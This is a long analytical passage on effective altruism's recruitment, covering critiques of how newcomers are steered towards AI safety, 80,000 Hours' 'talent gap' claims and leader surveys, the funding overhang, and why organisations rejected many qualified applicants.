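Nash wanted newcomers to reach the less familiar causes more directly. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, argued that the movement had led newcomers to these causes in a misleading way. Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, observed the movement's online discussions for four years without taking part and based the paper on 4,836 public documents.

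According to Gleiberman, effective altruism had two versions from the start. The public version was about giving to the world's poorest people, while the core version was about AI safety and other risks to humanity's future. Both used phrases such as "doing good". To a newcomer these meant paying for malaria nets, to a more involved member they might mean building the community, and to people at the centre they meant working full time on AI risk. Because the words stayed the same, each step towards the core seemed to follow from the last. Gleiberman called this a "credibility bridge" and thought that people who crossed it were being indoctrinated more than informed. Donations also shifted along the way, from poor people to grants and training for the movement's own members.

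Some of the documents in the paper are awkward for the movement. In 2011 a pseudonymous leader of Giving What We Can wrote that the group that became 80,000 Hours was right to talk publicly about lives saved and let "hardcore members" hear about existential risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, argued in 2015 that only sending money to Africa was obviously good enough to be the movement's public face. Jan Kulveit agreed that the far future mattered most, but he was still uneasy about the gap between the public message and the core members' priorities. He said it resembled the structure of a conspiracy or a church, though he admitted he was exaggerating. The blogger Ozy Brennan wanted members simply to say which cause they thought best. The paper is mainly descriptive, and Brennan's proposal is the closest it comes to an alternative.

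The funnel is weak evidence for this reading. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *The Funnel Model* has no step where people change causes, and CEA's levels don't depend on which cause a person supports. Gleiberman also describes core members as contributing through their careers rather than donations, but CEA's definition includes earning to give.

Surveys give better support for a link between people's engagement and the causes they prioritize. A report on the movement's 2017 survey found that newcomers typically put poverty first and branched out into other causes later. An analysis of the 2019 survey found that leaders' priorities matched those of the more engaged half of the community fairly well, while newer and less engaged people had different priorities.

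That pattern could arise because good arguments change people's minds, because people who still care most about poverty drift away, or because organisers advertise one cause to recruit for another. Gleiberman shows that some influential people favoured the last of these, but quotations can't show how common it was. The insiders disagreed openly with one another, which fits poorly with the "deliberate strategy" Gleiberman describes. The interest in AI wasn't a secret either, since 80,000 Hours had publicly ranked it first since 2016. Some members said they had changed their minds without feeling deceived, while others complained of a bait and switch.

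Counting engagement can't distinguish between these explanations. CEA would have to ask people which cause they favour when they arrive, ask again some years later, and find out why those who left did so. Even then, a steady movement towards AI safety might only mean that the arguments for it are good. Whether newcomers can judge those arguments fairly depends on what organisers tell them at the start. By 2019, a guide for local groups warned that an introduction which mentioned only poverty or animal welfare could leave people feeling misled.

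## 80,000 Hours and the talent gap

A talent funnel is a plan for moving people towards certain jobs. The careers charity 80,000 Hours asked whether money or people were harder to find for those jobs. In November 2015, its co-founder Ben Todd argued in *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* that it was usually people. The article popularised the term "talent gap", but three years later the charity was advising people to think twice before using the term.

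### The argument of 2015

Todd thought the movement favored causes that were short of money because its founders had started by asking how to spend money to do the most good. One writer on the EA Forum had argued that 50–80% of members should earn to give in the long run, mainly because the Against Malaria Foundation needs only a couple of staff to spend millions. Todd replied that GiveWell had picked that charity because it could use so much money with so few people. Anyone who started from GiveWell itself, which had enough money but struggled to find staff, would reach the opposite conclusion.

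In his definition, a cause has a talent gap for a particular skill if one more paid worker with that skill would produce much more progress than extra funding equal to the worker's salary. He restated this for economists in terms of elasticity, the percentage by which output grows when an input grows by 1%. There is a talent gap when the elasticity for the skill is much higher than the elasticity for the money needed to pay for it at market rates. The two versions agree, because one worker is the same fraction of the workforce as one salary is of the wage bill:

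elasticity for workers ÷ elasticity for their pay = progress from one more worker ÷ progress from one more salary

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field employs 50 researchers at $100,000 each. Hiring a 51st increases both the workforce and output by 2%, an elasticity of 1. An extra $100,000 in funding is also 2% of the $5 million wage bill. But no suitable researcher is available to hire, so the money goes on travel and equipment and raises output by only 0.2%, an elasticity of 0.1. One more researcher then raises output ten times as much as the money for one more salary. Todd didn't say how high this ratio had to be to count as "much more". He suggested asking the leaders of a cause how they would trade extra funding against new staff, which his charity later did.

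AI safety was one of Todd's main examples of a talent gap. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge had won large grants but might not be able to fill all their posts. Elon Musk had given $10 million for safety research, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had added $1 million, which it judged enough to fund the remaining good proposals. Todd knew of other rich donors who wanted to fund research but thought there were too few able researchers. He doubted that higher salaries would help much, since the skills took years to learn and few people were interested. Some funders worried instead that the research might not lead anywhere. Todd thought that solving this problem also required finding someone who could demonstrate progress.

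Todd expected money to become more plentiful over the next two to five years. He estimated that people earning to give would donate about ten times as much within a couple of years, because many had only just started well-paid careers. Open Philanthropy might eventually give away $8 billion but was granting only tens of millions a year. At a 5% return, $8 billion earns $400 million a year, so the fund would shrink only if grants exceeded that. Spending it down over 40 years would take a further $200 million a year. Todd saw nothing that would increase the number of skilled workers as quickly, because newcomers need training and funders need time to trust them.

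Todd also listed reasons to keep concentrating on money. Advice about donations is useful to more people, because anyone can help fill a funding gap but only people with the right skills can fill a talent gap. The effect of extra funding is also easier to test, since a funder can pay for more of a programme and measure the result in a randomised trial, whereas each hire is different. And a person who is "30% altruistic" can give away 30% of their income but can seldom do 30% of a job. Todd accepted these points and concluded that the movement had been right to start with money but should now turn to talent gaps. He addressed the essay only to people who thought they could do far more good than by giving cash to the world's poorest people, since cash transfers can absorb almost any sum.

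### What leaders said a colleague was worth

80,000 Hours put Todd's question to leaders and published the answers in *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017). The survey covered 38 people, mostly senior staff from 17 organisations, and most of them answered at a leaders' meeting in Oakland, California, in August 2017. Five worked at Open Philanthropy and three at 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours asked them to think of a typical recent hire, imagine that this person had not been available to anyone for a further three years, and say how much money their organisation would need in compensation.

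The median answer was $1.0 million for a senior hire and $250,000 for a junior one. The averages were much higher, at $7.6 million and $1.2 million. A single answer accounts for much of the senior average, which falls to $3.6 million without it. With 24 answers to the question, this drop implies that one leader valued three years of a colleague's work at roughly $100 million. The charity checked this answer and found it was not an error. The median is the safer figure because one extreme answer barely affects it.

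The charity also asked how much more good each organisation would do over three years if its funding doubled, or if its quality-adjusted pool of applicants doubled. The median answers from 18 people were 28% for funding and 40% for applicants. Weighted by the size of the organisation, the averages were 28% and 49%. Leaders thus preferred more applicants to more funding, but by a much smaller margin than the dollar figures suggest. The comparison also leaves out cost, which was known for doubling a budget but not for doubling the supply of good applicants.

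In June 2018 the charity repeated the survey with 37 people, again mostly at a meeting in Oakland, and reported the results in *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). The last two rows show how much leaders thought a lack of talent or money held their organisations back, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Leaders' answers | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior hire for three years, median | $1.0 million | $3.0 million |
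| Senior hire for three years, average | $7.6 million | $7.4 million |
| Junior hire for three years, median | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Junior hire for three years, average | $1.2 million | $1.05 million |
| Held back by lack of talent, average | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Held back by lack of funding, average | 1.1 | 1.5 |

80,000 Hours called the two sets of valuations very similar. The averages were, but the senior median tripled. With fewer than 30 answers, ranging from a few hundred thousand dollars to $20 million or more, a median can easily jump without any real change. The question's wording had also changed. Leaders now had to imagine a colleague stopping work for three years, which may feel like a greater loss than never having found them. Some had probably read the previous year's results, and the charity worried that this had primed them to give high figures.

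The lists of scarce skills are more useful to someone choosing a career. In 2018, 20 respondents, up from ten a year earlier, said their own organisation would need more operations staff, who run finance, offices and hiring. For the movement as a whole, policy experts came first with 23 votes, followed by operations with 21 and machine learning with 19. Nobody thought the movement needed more people "extremely enthusiastic about effective altruism". The charity suspected that the movement already had plenty of them. If so, employers were not short of engagement, which CEA's funnel was designed to increase.

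Even so, the same leaders supported CEA's decision to work near the bottom of the funnel. In both years they thought the main bottleneck was getting people who were already involved to work full time on important problems, and then helping them achieve more, and that reaching new people mattered less. 80,000 Hours agreed, and had shifted its material towards these later stages. But most respondents were employers, who see the lack of good candidates for jobs at their own organisations more clearly than the lack of newcomers.

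### A trained colleague and the next applicant

Readers soon wondered why these organisations were hiring slowly and turning away people who looked qualified if one more employee was worth millions. The charity replied in October 2018 with an EA Forum post, *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value…*. It pointed out that the leaders had valued people they already employed. They had already found and trained these people and knew they had worked out well. A future hire would take up senior staff's time and might turn out badly. Most of the organisations had fewer than 30 staff and could take on only a few newcomers at once.

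80,000 Hours' May 2019 follow-up, *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?*, illustrated the problem with three imaginary candidates who each need $100,000 worth of a manager's time a year.

| Imaginary candidate | Yearly output | Cost of management | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $150,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| B | $110,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| C | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |

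A produces only 36% more than B but adds five times as much value, and C adds nothing. An organisation that employs A would lose a great deal if A left, but nothing by rejecting C. Organisations can therefore value their staff highly and still reject applicants often, so applicants can learn little about their own chances from those valuations.

The figures also depend on how much a leader values money. A leader who can raise whatever the organisation needs will readily give up a large donation, and so will name a high price even for an ordinary colleague. Leaders were supposed to consider passing spare money on to others, but the charity doubted that they had. Many had thought about the question for only a couple of minutes, and they had reason to think well of people they had chosen themselves.

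Very high values for a single hire are possible. GiveWell had about 25 employees and directed about $100 million a year to charities, or $4 million per employee. Someone who made the full $100 million a few percent more effective each year could be worth millions of dollars over three years. 80,000 Hours still thought the survey figures were probably too high, and advised people not to base career decisions on them.

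The staff member who had written the question said its framing was probably a mistake. A draft replacement asked leaders to imagine a genie offering either to create a new applicant, better than the next best by as much as their last hire had seemed to be, or to give a sum of money to whichever organisations they named. This would remove two of the problems, since the person is still only an applicant and the money can go anywhere. Similar surveys continued, and in Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey*, 25 attendees at a leaders' meeting again said how valuable different kinds of hire would be.

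### The corrections of 2018

In November 2018 the charity published nine corrections under the title *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* (2018), and accepted part of the blame for the confusion. The main one was that fields are short of specific skills and seldom of talent in general. 80,000 Hours named four kinds of people that work on AI most needed:

- machine learning researchers who understand AI safety, especially those able to define new lines of research
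- operations staff who can run a small non-profit or an academic institute and understand the long-term issues
- strategy and policy researchers who can make sense of questions that nobody has yet framed clearly
- policy experts with the experience to hold influential government posts and a commitment to the problem

The gaps exist because few people fit any of these descriptions. More specific needs are harder to fill, so a talent gap may be evidence that most people can't easily help. Todd had conceded in 2015 that any one gap suits only a fraction of people, but a reader could easily take "talent gap" to mean that any capable person would find work. At least one job-seeker understood it that way, according to *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research*.

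The charity said that a typical employer accepts between 1% and 10% of applicants, so an employer three times as keen to hire would accept between 3% and 30% and still reject most of them. It advised people with the right skills to apply but keep a good backup plan.

It also offered a narrower definition, under which an organisation is talent-constrained if someone who could take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more to it by taking the job than by earning to give. Unlike the 2015 version, this definition applies to an organisation rather than a whole cause, and it compares the job with what the person could donate rather than with the salary. It covers only people who could get the job, so it is no guide for anyone else.

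Other corrections undid the original essay's striking contrast between money and people. An organisation can lack both, or neither. Several in the 2018 survey reported no serious shortage of either, and the charity suggested that they might need managers or better ideas instead. Shortages can also end quickly. Some jobs that had been hard to fill attracted so many good applicants a couple of years later that employers couldn't tell which were best. A student who trains for five years to fill a gap may find that it has closed. In 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (2020), Todd recommended that people think about which kinds of person a problem lacks and stop describing it as talent-constrained or not.

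### Different causes, different gaps

One of the nine corrections was that shortages vary from problem to problem. Spartz (2018) had made this case six months earlier in *“EA” doesn’t have a talent gap*. She thought that people who said the movement needed money and people who said it needed talent were both right, but were thinking of different cause areas.

| Cause | People needed | Money needed |
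|---|---|---|
| Global poverty | About 10 | About $86 million |
| Animal welfare | 100 or more | Depends on whether one agrees with the main funder |
| AI | About 50 | Little |
| Organisations serving the whole movement | About 20 | Depends on whether one agrees with the main funder |

If each donor gave half of a $100,000 salary, 1,720 donors would be needed to supply the $86 million. Somebody who cares most about poverty therefore has a good reason to earn to give. Spartz was unsure of the numbers, particularly for AI. She counted mainly what existing organisations could use, and one commenter objected that the world needs far more than ten additional development economists.

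Spartz and Todd seem to contradict each other about animals. In 2015 Todd had named factory farming as the main exception to his argument, because charities in that field had plenty of enthusiastic volunteers but couldn't afford to hire them. The situation had probably changed since then. Lewis Bollard, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on farm animals, said in 2017 that money had been the main shortage until about eighteen months earlier, when his organisation began making grants. A single large funder could apparently shift a small field's main shortage from money to people within two years.

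80,000 Hours agreed that different causes have different needs. In a reply to Spartz, it said it usually used "talent-constrained" to mean that people who shared the movement's aims could do more good through direct work than through donations, given its own ranking of problems. Under that definition, the general claim was partly about which causes matter most. Someone who ranked poverty above AI could accept every fact in the surveys and still decide to earn to give.

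### Why not pay more?

Another commenter under Spartz's post suspected that animal charities lacked staff largely because they paid badly. If so, their talent gap was partly a funding gap. Todd's short definition can hide this because it compares a worker with that worker's salary, and a low salary makes the worker look more valuable by comparison. His version with elasticities avoids the problem by using market rates.

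More than a year before Todd's essay, Naik (2014) had asked in *On the concept of "talent-constrained" organizations* why an organisation that would turn down a large donation in order to hire an outstanding person doesn't offer that money to the person. It may not have the cash, or its managers may want people who will work for little out of conviction. They may also fear that existing staff would resent the high salary or that funders would object to it. Naik was not convinced by the simplest explanation, that suitable people are very rare. Outstanding people look at pay before they apply, so an organisation that advertises ordinary salaries may never hear from them.

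The leaders in the 2017 survey gave several of these reasons. One guessed that a 50% rise in salaries would increase hiring by about 10% and total costs by about 30%. Others had to follow the pay limits of a university or other institution, or said that qualified people didn't exist. One thought that enough people could eventually do the work, so the real difficulty was learning to trust and train them.

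Raising pay to attract a new hire is expensive if fairness requires giving existing staff the same rise. 80,000 Hours gave the example of an employer that gives ten equally paid staff a 10% rise to attract an eleventh. If the ten earn $60,000 each (an invented figure), the wage bill goes from $600,000 to $726,000, so the newcomer effectively costs $126,000, which is $66,000 more than at the old salary. But the median leader in 2017 valued a senior hire at $1.0 million over three years, or about $333,000 a year. A leader who believed this should have been willing to pay the extra $66,000 for another such hire. Either the rise would not have attracted one, or the valuation was too high.

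A footnote to Todd's 2015 essay supports the first possibility. A donor can count malaria nets, but it is very hard to judge day to day whether AI risk research is going well. The donor has to rely on the researcher's motives, which a high salary can't guarantee. Todd concluded that only people who cared deeply about the subject were worth hiring, and that such people were scarce. One leader in the survey went further, saying that the most suitable candidates were also the most altruistic, so higher pay would do little to attract them. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* objects that some people who believe strongly in the mission still need much higher pay than others, for example because they are further along in their careers. Willingness to accept a low salary is therefore poor evidence of either altruism or ability.

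The theory and the objection can both be true, because employers may have good reason to insist on trustworthy people and may still lose some of them by paying too little. Neither the surveys nor the examples show how many people they lose this way.

### More money than people in 2021

In *Is effective altruism growing?*, published by 80,000 Hours in July 2021, Todd returned to the balance of money and people. He warned that his figures were very rough. He estimated that yearly donations had risen from about $160 million in 2015 to $420 million in early 2020, or 21% a year, roughly as fast as the number of people had grown. Open Philanthropy had reached $200–300 million a year by 2017, then held its grants steady for several years while it assessed its results and built up its staff. The rapid rise in spending that Todd had predicted in 2015 had stalled, partly because there were too few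 people to manage it.

The money that donors had committed but not yet spent had grown much faster, from about $10 billion to $46 billion. Technology shares had risen, and Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had become rich through the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The movement had about 7,400 active members, about 14% more than a year earlier. Todd called the surplus of money a "funding overhang" and illustrated it with partly invented numbers. He assumed that the movement's donors would employ 30% of its members at $100,000 each and could spend 2% of their capital every year forever.

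| Todd's illustration | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Committed money | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Members | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Yearly income from the money | $200 million | $1,000 million |
| Yearly cost of employing 30% of members | $75 million | $225 million |
| Overhang | $125 million | $775 million |

The overhang is income minus salaries, so when income falls, the overhang falls by a larger proportion. If the $50 billion fell by half, income would drop to $500 million and the overhang to $275 million, a fall of nearly two-thirds. About $39 billion of Todd's estimated $46 billion came from two sources, Good Ventures and FTX, and he warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value in a crash. The calculation also leaves out uses of the money other than members' salaries, such as paying outside academics or buying malaria nets. Todd thought it less obvious that global health had an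 overhang.

He concluded that the movement most needed people who could put large sums to good use: researchers with ideas for big projects, managers to run them, and grantmakers to judge them. He would typically give up one more person well suited to such a role only in exchange for a donor giving at least $3 million a year, and often more than $10 million. These figures are one person's intuitions, and they have the same weakness as the leaders' survey answers, since money seems less valuable to someone who thinks there is already plenty of it.

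A few months later Todd stopped using this term too, and explained why in *Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'* (2022). He argued that the phrase implied a correct amount of money, beyond which more was useless. He preferred to talk about a bar, the lowest cost-effectiveness at which a project is still worth funding. More money lowers the bar, and less money or better projects raise it. In about 2015, GiveWell's bar was roughly ten times the cost-effectiveness of cash transfers. It fell to seven times in 2021 and rose to eight in 2022, after the markets dropped and GiveWell found more good projects than it expected.

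In a comment on the post, Cotton-Barratt wrote that he thought the old term was still useful. An extra million dollars might be very valuable over the long run but pay for almost no additional work this year, because nobody was available to do it. He wanted a word for that situation and didn't think "the bar" described it.

Agarwalla complained that 80,000 Hours repeatedly presented a simple idea to a wide audience, although its specific advice suited only a few readers, and later announced that people had taken it too far. She cited earning to give, management consulting, talent gaps and, most recently, the funding overhang. Todd partly agreed, and said earning to give had done the most damage. He didn't think the overhang had led anyone into the wrong career, and noted that 80,000 Hours had not retracted most of its main advice in this way. He asked whether it would be better to publish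 half as often and check more carefully first.

FTX collapsed in November 2022. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) described the anger and confusion among people who had counted on the money. Open Philanthropy announced in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that it would raise its bar for funding, though it still expected to spend billions of dollars on longtermist causes over the coming decades. The bar may fall again if AI company staff give away as much as people in the field now expect.

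Jobs had been scarce even when money was most plentiful. In 2021 Todd counted about 40 suitable openings posted on the 80,000 Hours job board over two months, a rate of 240 a year. He estimated that about 1,000 active members were early in their careers and looking for jobs like these.

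## Rejected applicants and the shortage of people to judge them

When 80,000 Hours corrected its advice on talent gaps in November 2018, some readers had already spent months applying for the jobs it had called hard to fill. One of them described the experience under a pseudonym on the EA Forum in February 2019. The post, *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, drew more individual votes than any earlier post that readers could find. It also started a debate, which lasted until 2021, about why organisations that said they lacked talent were rejecting so many talented applicants.

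### Twenty applications

The applicant had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. In 12 months they applied for 20 positions in longtermist work, grantmaking and movement building, and received no offers. They abandoned three of the applications, and one organisation decided not to hire anybody.

The applications took about 300 hours, or seven to eight weeks full-time. Applying for a research fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute took 50 hours, and writing a grant proposal to Open Philanthropy took 40. Applications for two jobs in which the applicant reached the last stage took 32 hours each. The applicant was paid for this time in only four of the 20 processes.

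Good applicants lose the most time, because weaker ones are eliminated early. At Charity Science, another employer in the movement, 85% of applicants were eliminated after ten hours or less. Tests without a time limit make the problem worse. Open Philanthropy told applicants that people usually spent two to eight hours on one of its tests. The applicant spent 16 hours on it, and three acquaintances spent 8, 16 and 24. After reading this, Open Philanthropy added a limit to its draft instructions. Five years later, *On failing to get EA jobs* still asked organisations to put short tasks first and long ones last.

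One reader reported more than 20 failed applications in seven months. People who had failed to find work had more reason to comment than people who had succeeded, so the replies can't show how common the experience was. But an employer soon confirmed that it had turned away many strong candidates.

### Open Philanthropy's hiring round

Open Philanthropy announced openings for "generalist" research analysts in February 2018 (Muehlhauser 2019, *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*). Luke Muehlhauser, who managed the round, put applicants through a résumé screen, three remote work tests, an interview and a paid three-month trial.

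| Open Philanthropy's 2018 round | People |
|---|---|
| Had a very strong résumé and seemed committed to the mission | More than 100 |
| Did best on the work tests | 58 |
| Received an invitation to the trial | 17 |
| Took part in the trial | 12 |
| Got a job | 5 |

One of the five did so well on the tests that Open Philanthropy skipped the trial. Muehlhauser didn't say how many people applied, though one applicant put the number at many hundreds. For every person who got a job, at least twenty applicants had very strong résumés.

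Muehlhauser concluded that the pool of talent was strong but Open Philanthropy was weak at assessing and using it. In most cases staff couldn't tell who suited the job until about two months into the trial, and he doubted they could cut that to less than four to six weeks. Much of the work was new to the organisation, so it had no finished examples to show, and he thought proper training materials could take years to write.

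In a comment under *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, Muehlhauser added that the process probably rejected many people who would have done the job well, at least after three months' training. A high score on the third test suggested that someone might be a good fit. The staff often learned nothing from a middling or low score, because a good candidate could do badly for many reasons.

Trying out more people at length would have taken a great deal of work. Three-month trials for twelve people came to 36 months, or nine months for each of the four people hired that way. Two-month trials for all 58 of the best performers would have taken 116 months, nearly ten years, not counting the supervisors' time. According to Karnofsky, in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Open Philanthropy did not advertise its next analyst round publicly and planned to try out far fewer people, with a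 trial designed for each.

### Four explanations

*Collection of constraints in EA* (Agarwalla, 2020) gathers the many explanations that people in the movement had proposed, including shortages of contacts, specific skills, coordination and willingness to take risks. Four explanations apply most directly to the rejected applicants, and each implies a different remedy.

| Explanation | Remedy | Evidence that would support it |
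|---|---|---|
| The advice was misleading | Publish the odds and recommend a wider range of careers | Employers easily fill their jobs, and the competition surprises applicants |
| Too few people can judge applicants and projects | Train more judges, or make judging cheaper | Good candidates and projects fail because nobody has the time or knowledge to assess them |
| There are too few managers | Develop managers and mentors | Employers recognise good candidates but can't supervise them |
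| Newcomers have too few defined tasks | Divide large problems into smaller pieces | Rejected applicants do useful work once they have a clear task |

### Misleading advice

In *The career and the community*, Ngo (2019) called the phrase "talent-constrained" very misleading and said it had left recent graduates disillusioned with the movement when they did not get the jobs they expected. He worried that the newer emphasis on specific skills would also mislead people, because influence depends on credentials and contacts too. He advised most people to spend the first years of their careers building all three, usually outside the movement's own organisations.

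The anonymous applicant's story supports him. They had read most of 80,000 Hours' advice, gone to several EA Global conferences and talked to dozens of people, and still thought it would be easy to get hired. They asked ten well-informed people to rank their options, and six put the analyst job at Open Philanthropy first. Staff at other organisations were surprised to hear of the rejections. Personal invitations to apply also raised false hopes. A friend of the applicant described one as very close to a job offer. Muehlhauser replied that most of Open Philanthropy's invitations were only lightly personalised. The applicant wanted employers to state how many invitations they sent and how many people applied last time.

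When the applicant reached the last stage, employers usually told them they were good enough to hire but someone else was better. If that was true, these employers could judge the candidates but had more good ones than jobs. If employers had been honest about the odds, the applicant would have saved several weeks, but there would still have been too few jobs.

They might also have kept good people away. Muehlhauser urged readers to keep applying, because some of his recent hires had said they probably wouldn't have applied without encouragement.

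### Too few trusted judges

On 9 March 2019 an anonymous post, *EA is vetting-constrained*, offered an explanation under which more jobs were possible. Agarwalla names its author as Toon Alfrink, who stayed anonymous to avoid harming projects that needed money from the funders the post criticised. Alfrink pointed out that the movement had billions of dollars and plenty of able people looking for work, and estimated that it had at least 10 to 20 young organisations that would gladly use the money to employ them. Alfrink argued that the movement lacked vetting, which means judging whether a person or project is good enough to hire, fund or mentor.

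Alfrink considered two reasons why funders might turn these organisations down. Funders might have assessed the organisations and found them too weak, or they might lack the staff to assess them and so fund established organisations instead. Alfrink thought both were probably true and gave two examples of the second. One funder interviewed a start-up, rejected it, and admitted to relying on references because it lacked the expertise to evaluate the project. Another start-up approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which postponed its decision from November to December, then until after the holidays, and still hadn't replied.

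Funders only partly agreed. The manager of the EA Meta Fund, which supports organisations that serve the movement, had received fewer applications than expected and had time to spare. The fund accepted about a quarter of the applications. About half were clearly not good enough, and a closer look at the borderline ones usually confirmed the manager's first impression. A year later the fund was still getting only about 12 applications a round. The manager thought mentoring and actively encouraging potential founders was more important than finding more judges for the fund.

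A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy thought Alfrink's diagnosis was roughly right but too narrow. In their view, the easy grants had already been made, and many of the remaining projects needed a clearer idea, advice or a team, as well as someone to assess them. They suspected lowering the standard would do harm, but didn't explain why.

These replies are useful evidence about workload, but a funder seldom finds out whether a project it rejected would have succeeded. A better test would be to fund a few randomly chosen borderline rejections and see how they turn out. The two reasons Alfrink distinguished also overlap because, as one commenter noted, the amount of vetting a funder needs depends on how high its standards are.

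One commenter proposed training new judges through donor lotteries, in which donors pool their money and the winner decides where it goes. If 100 people each put $10,000 into one of ten lotteries, ten winners would have $100,000 each to give away. That is enough to support a small organisation for a year, and the winners would learn from seeing the results.

### Why vetting is hard to scale

Employers in the movement often trusted people because they already knew them. Arnold (2019) wrote in *Dealing with Network Constraints* that when he joined the team behind LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality, its two members already knew him well enough to judge what he could do. The team then hired about one person a year and grew to five. Arnold thought that most of the movement's organisations had begun this way, and that being known by few people held newcomers back more than a lack of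 skill did. He guessed that 5 to 30 organisations were hiring a total of 5 to 100 people a year.

An employer without such knowledge has to rely on tests, and a stricter test passes fewer unsuitable applicants but rejects more suitable ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 applicants would do a job well. A lenient test passes 8 of the 10, along with 12 of the other 90, so most of those who pass are unsuitable. A strict test passes 4 of the 10 and only 1 of the 90. Four of the five who pass are now suitable, but the employer has rejected 6 of the 10 people it wanted. An employer that fears a bad hire will choose the strict test. *your goal isn't really to get a job* likewise says that employers often prefer one person they know to be very good to several who may be better but whose skills are hard to verify.

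Small organisations have good reason to fear a bad hire. In a team of five, one unsuitable person is a fifth of the staff and takes up the time of the other four. An employer who commented on *After one year of applying for EA jobs* had previously hired about 20 people elsewhere, spending 20 to 40 hours on each role. Their first hire for an effective altruist role took eight months and hundreds of hours. The role was unusual, but the employer also worried that firing someone would cause lasting reputational damage in a community where everybody knew everybody. They eventually made offers to two people they had noted as strong very early on. Next time, they planned to decide quickly and treat the first three months as a real test.

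Adding judges doesn't fully solve the problem, because somebody has to judge them too. One commenter on Alfrink's post suspected that they would do more good as a grantmaker than in their current job, but didn't know how to find out. Jan Kulveit, a researcher who also replied, thought that the scarcest resource was the time of senior people with expertise and good judgement, and that new grantmakers would still have to consult them about complicated projects. Another commenter objected that venture capitalists are rarely leading experts in the fields they invest in and rely heavily on the quality of the founders. The comparison seems right for projects such as running events, but less so for AI risk research, whose progress, as Todd had noted, is hard to judge.

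In 2021, Alfrink added a proposal to the post that avoids some of this difficulty by having funders observe how recipients do instead of predicting it. Funders would readily make a small first grant, talk to the recipient about once a month, and stop paying as soon as they lost confidence. A donor had once funded one of Alfrink's projects this way, and Alfrink took the donor's withdrawal as good evidence that it was time to quit.

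Relying on personal contacts takes even less effort, but it excludes people who lack them. Of the 58 applicants who did best on Open Philanthropy's tests, 90% had heard of the job from several sources in its existing networks, and none had come through cold outreach. The networks may have contained the best candidates, but Muehlhauser also suspected that one test had unduly rewarded familiarity with particular ideas, which people in those networks were more likely to have. A contributor to a later discussion, *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, argued that networks reflect bias as well as merit, and that a full hiring round is fairer because anyone can apply.

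### Too few managers

Arnold returned to the subject two years later in *Mentorship, Management, and Mysterious Old Wizards* (2021). He distinguished managers, who work out what needs doing and who should do it, from mentors, who help people learn skills and plan their careers. He guessed that the movement lacked managers most and mentors almost as much. The best of them were already busy, so any time they spent on newcomers took them away from other valuable work, and new ones would take years to develop. Todd had expressed a similar view on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2020, when he named organisational capacity, infrastructure and management among the main bottlenecks.

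Open Philanthropy's experience fits this explanation at least as well as it fits a shortage of judges. Muehlhauser believed that several of the people he rejected could excel there in future, but the organisation first had to define the work and learn to teach it. He also offered to introduce some of the strongest to other employers. Whether they found jobs is a useful test, because if judging were the only obstacle, other organisations could hire Open Philanthropy's finalists without repeating its tests, and most would soon find work. When he wrote his report, Muehlhauser expected to wait several more months to learn how many had found jobs.

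A commenter told Arnold that many good mentors stop mentoring when no programme finds mentees for them, and Arnold accepted the point. If the commenter was right, part of the shortage would be fairly easy to fix, since matching mentors with mentees takes less work than training new mentors.

Arnold's "mysterious old wizards" require even fewer resources. These are respected people who seek someone out, perhaps for a single lunch, and tell them to aim higher. Arnold tried to check whether such encounters matter but found no clear answer. Open Philanthropy's figures offer slight support: Muehlhauser thought that three of its five new analysts each had at least a 25% chance of not applying without personal encouragement.

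### Too little structure

Three days before Alfrink's post, Kulveit (2019) argued in *What to do with people?* that effective altruism lacked ways to divide up its work. He began with a remark by Nick Beckstead about Teach for America, which trains large numbers of graduates for one clearly defined job. Effective altruism had nothing similar except earning to give. Its members had learned to look for the single best option, so hundreds of people with similar degrees and little practical experience applied to be research analysts at Open Philanthropy.

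Kulveit estimated that the applicants for some jobs together spent years of work competing for them. This is plausible, since 200 people spending 20 hours each would use 4,000 hours, or two working years.

He wanted people to break a large problem into parts and find somebody for each part. Someone interested in movement building, for example, might notice that hardly anyone was studying how conferences change what people do, and start there. Careers advisers could send students to specialists in their subject and write down what they knew so that local organisers could use it. He guessed that such a system could serve about a hundred times as many people as one organisation that selected only the most promising.

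A reader suggested that earning to give could already absorb an almost unlimited number of people. Kulveit asked in reply how much more good work would get done if Open Philanthropy had another $1 billion. He admitted that some problems might not divide neatly and that large structures are hard to steer. He was less worried about a shortage of people able to build such structures, because he thought many newcomers were as capable as the founders of the existing organisations.

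Kulveit's plan does not provide for pay or supervision. He conceded that the work might be valuable without being a job, but this does little for people who need a salary. Someone must also choose the tasks and check the results, so the plan still needs some of the experienced people whom Arnold and Alfrink thought were scarce. It would take less of their time if they could write down their open questions once for many people to use. One of his examples was the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford, whose research agenda was too long for its core staff. He suggested that participants in the AI Safety Camp, a grassroots programme for newcomers, could take on some of the smaller questions.

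## How AI safety divided the route into courses, fellowships and placements

Kulveit wanted to give newcomers small, well-defined pieces of work. From about 2020, AI safety organisations instead built a more conventional series of programmes, each preparing people for the next. Before then, someone in Cambridge who was curious about the field could do little more than join a discussion group that read a paper or blog post at each meeting. Newcomers couldn't tell whether they needed to know machine learning, and some keen ones soon stopped coming. By 2026 a newcomer could take a course, a bootcamp and a fellowship, then move into a paid post in a government office.

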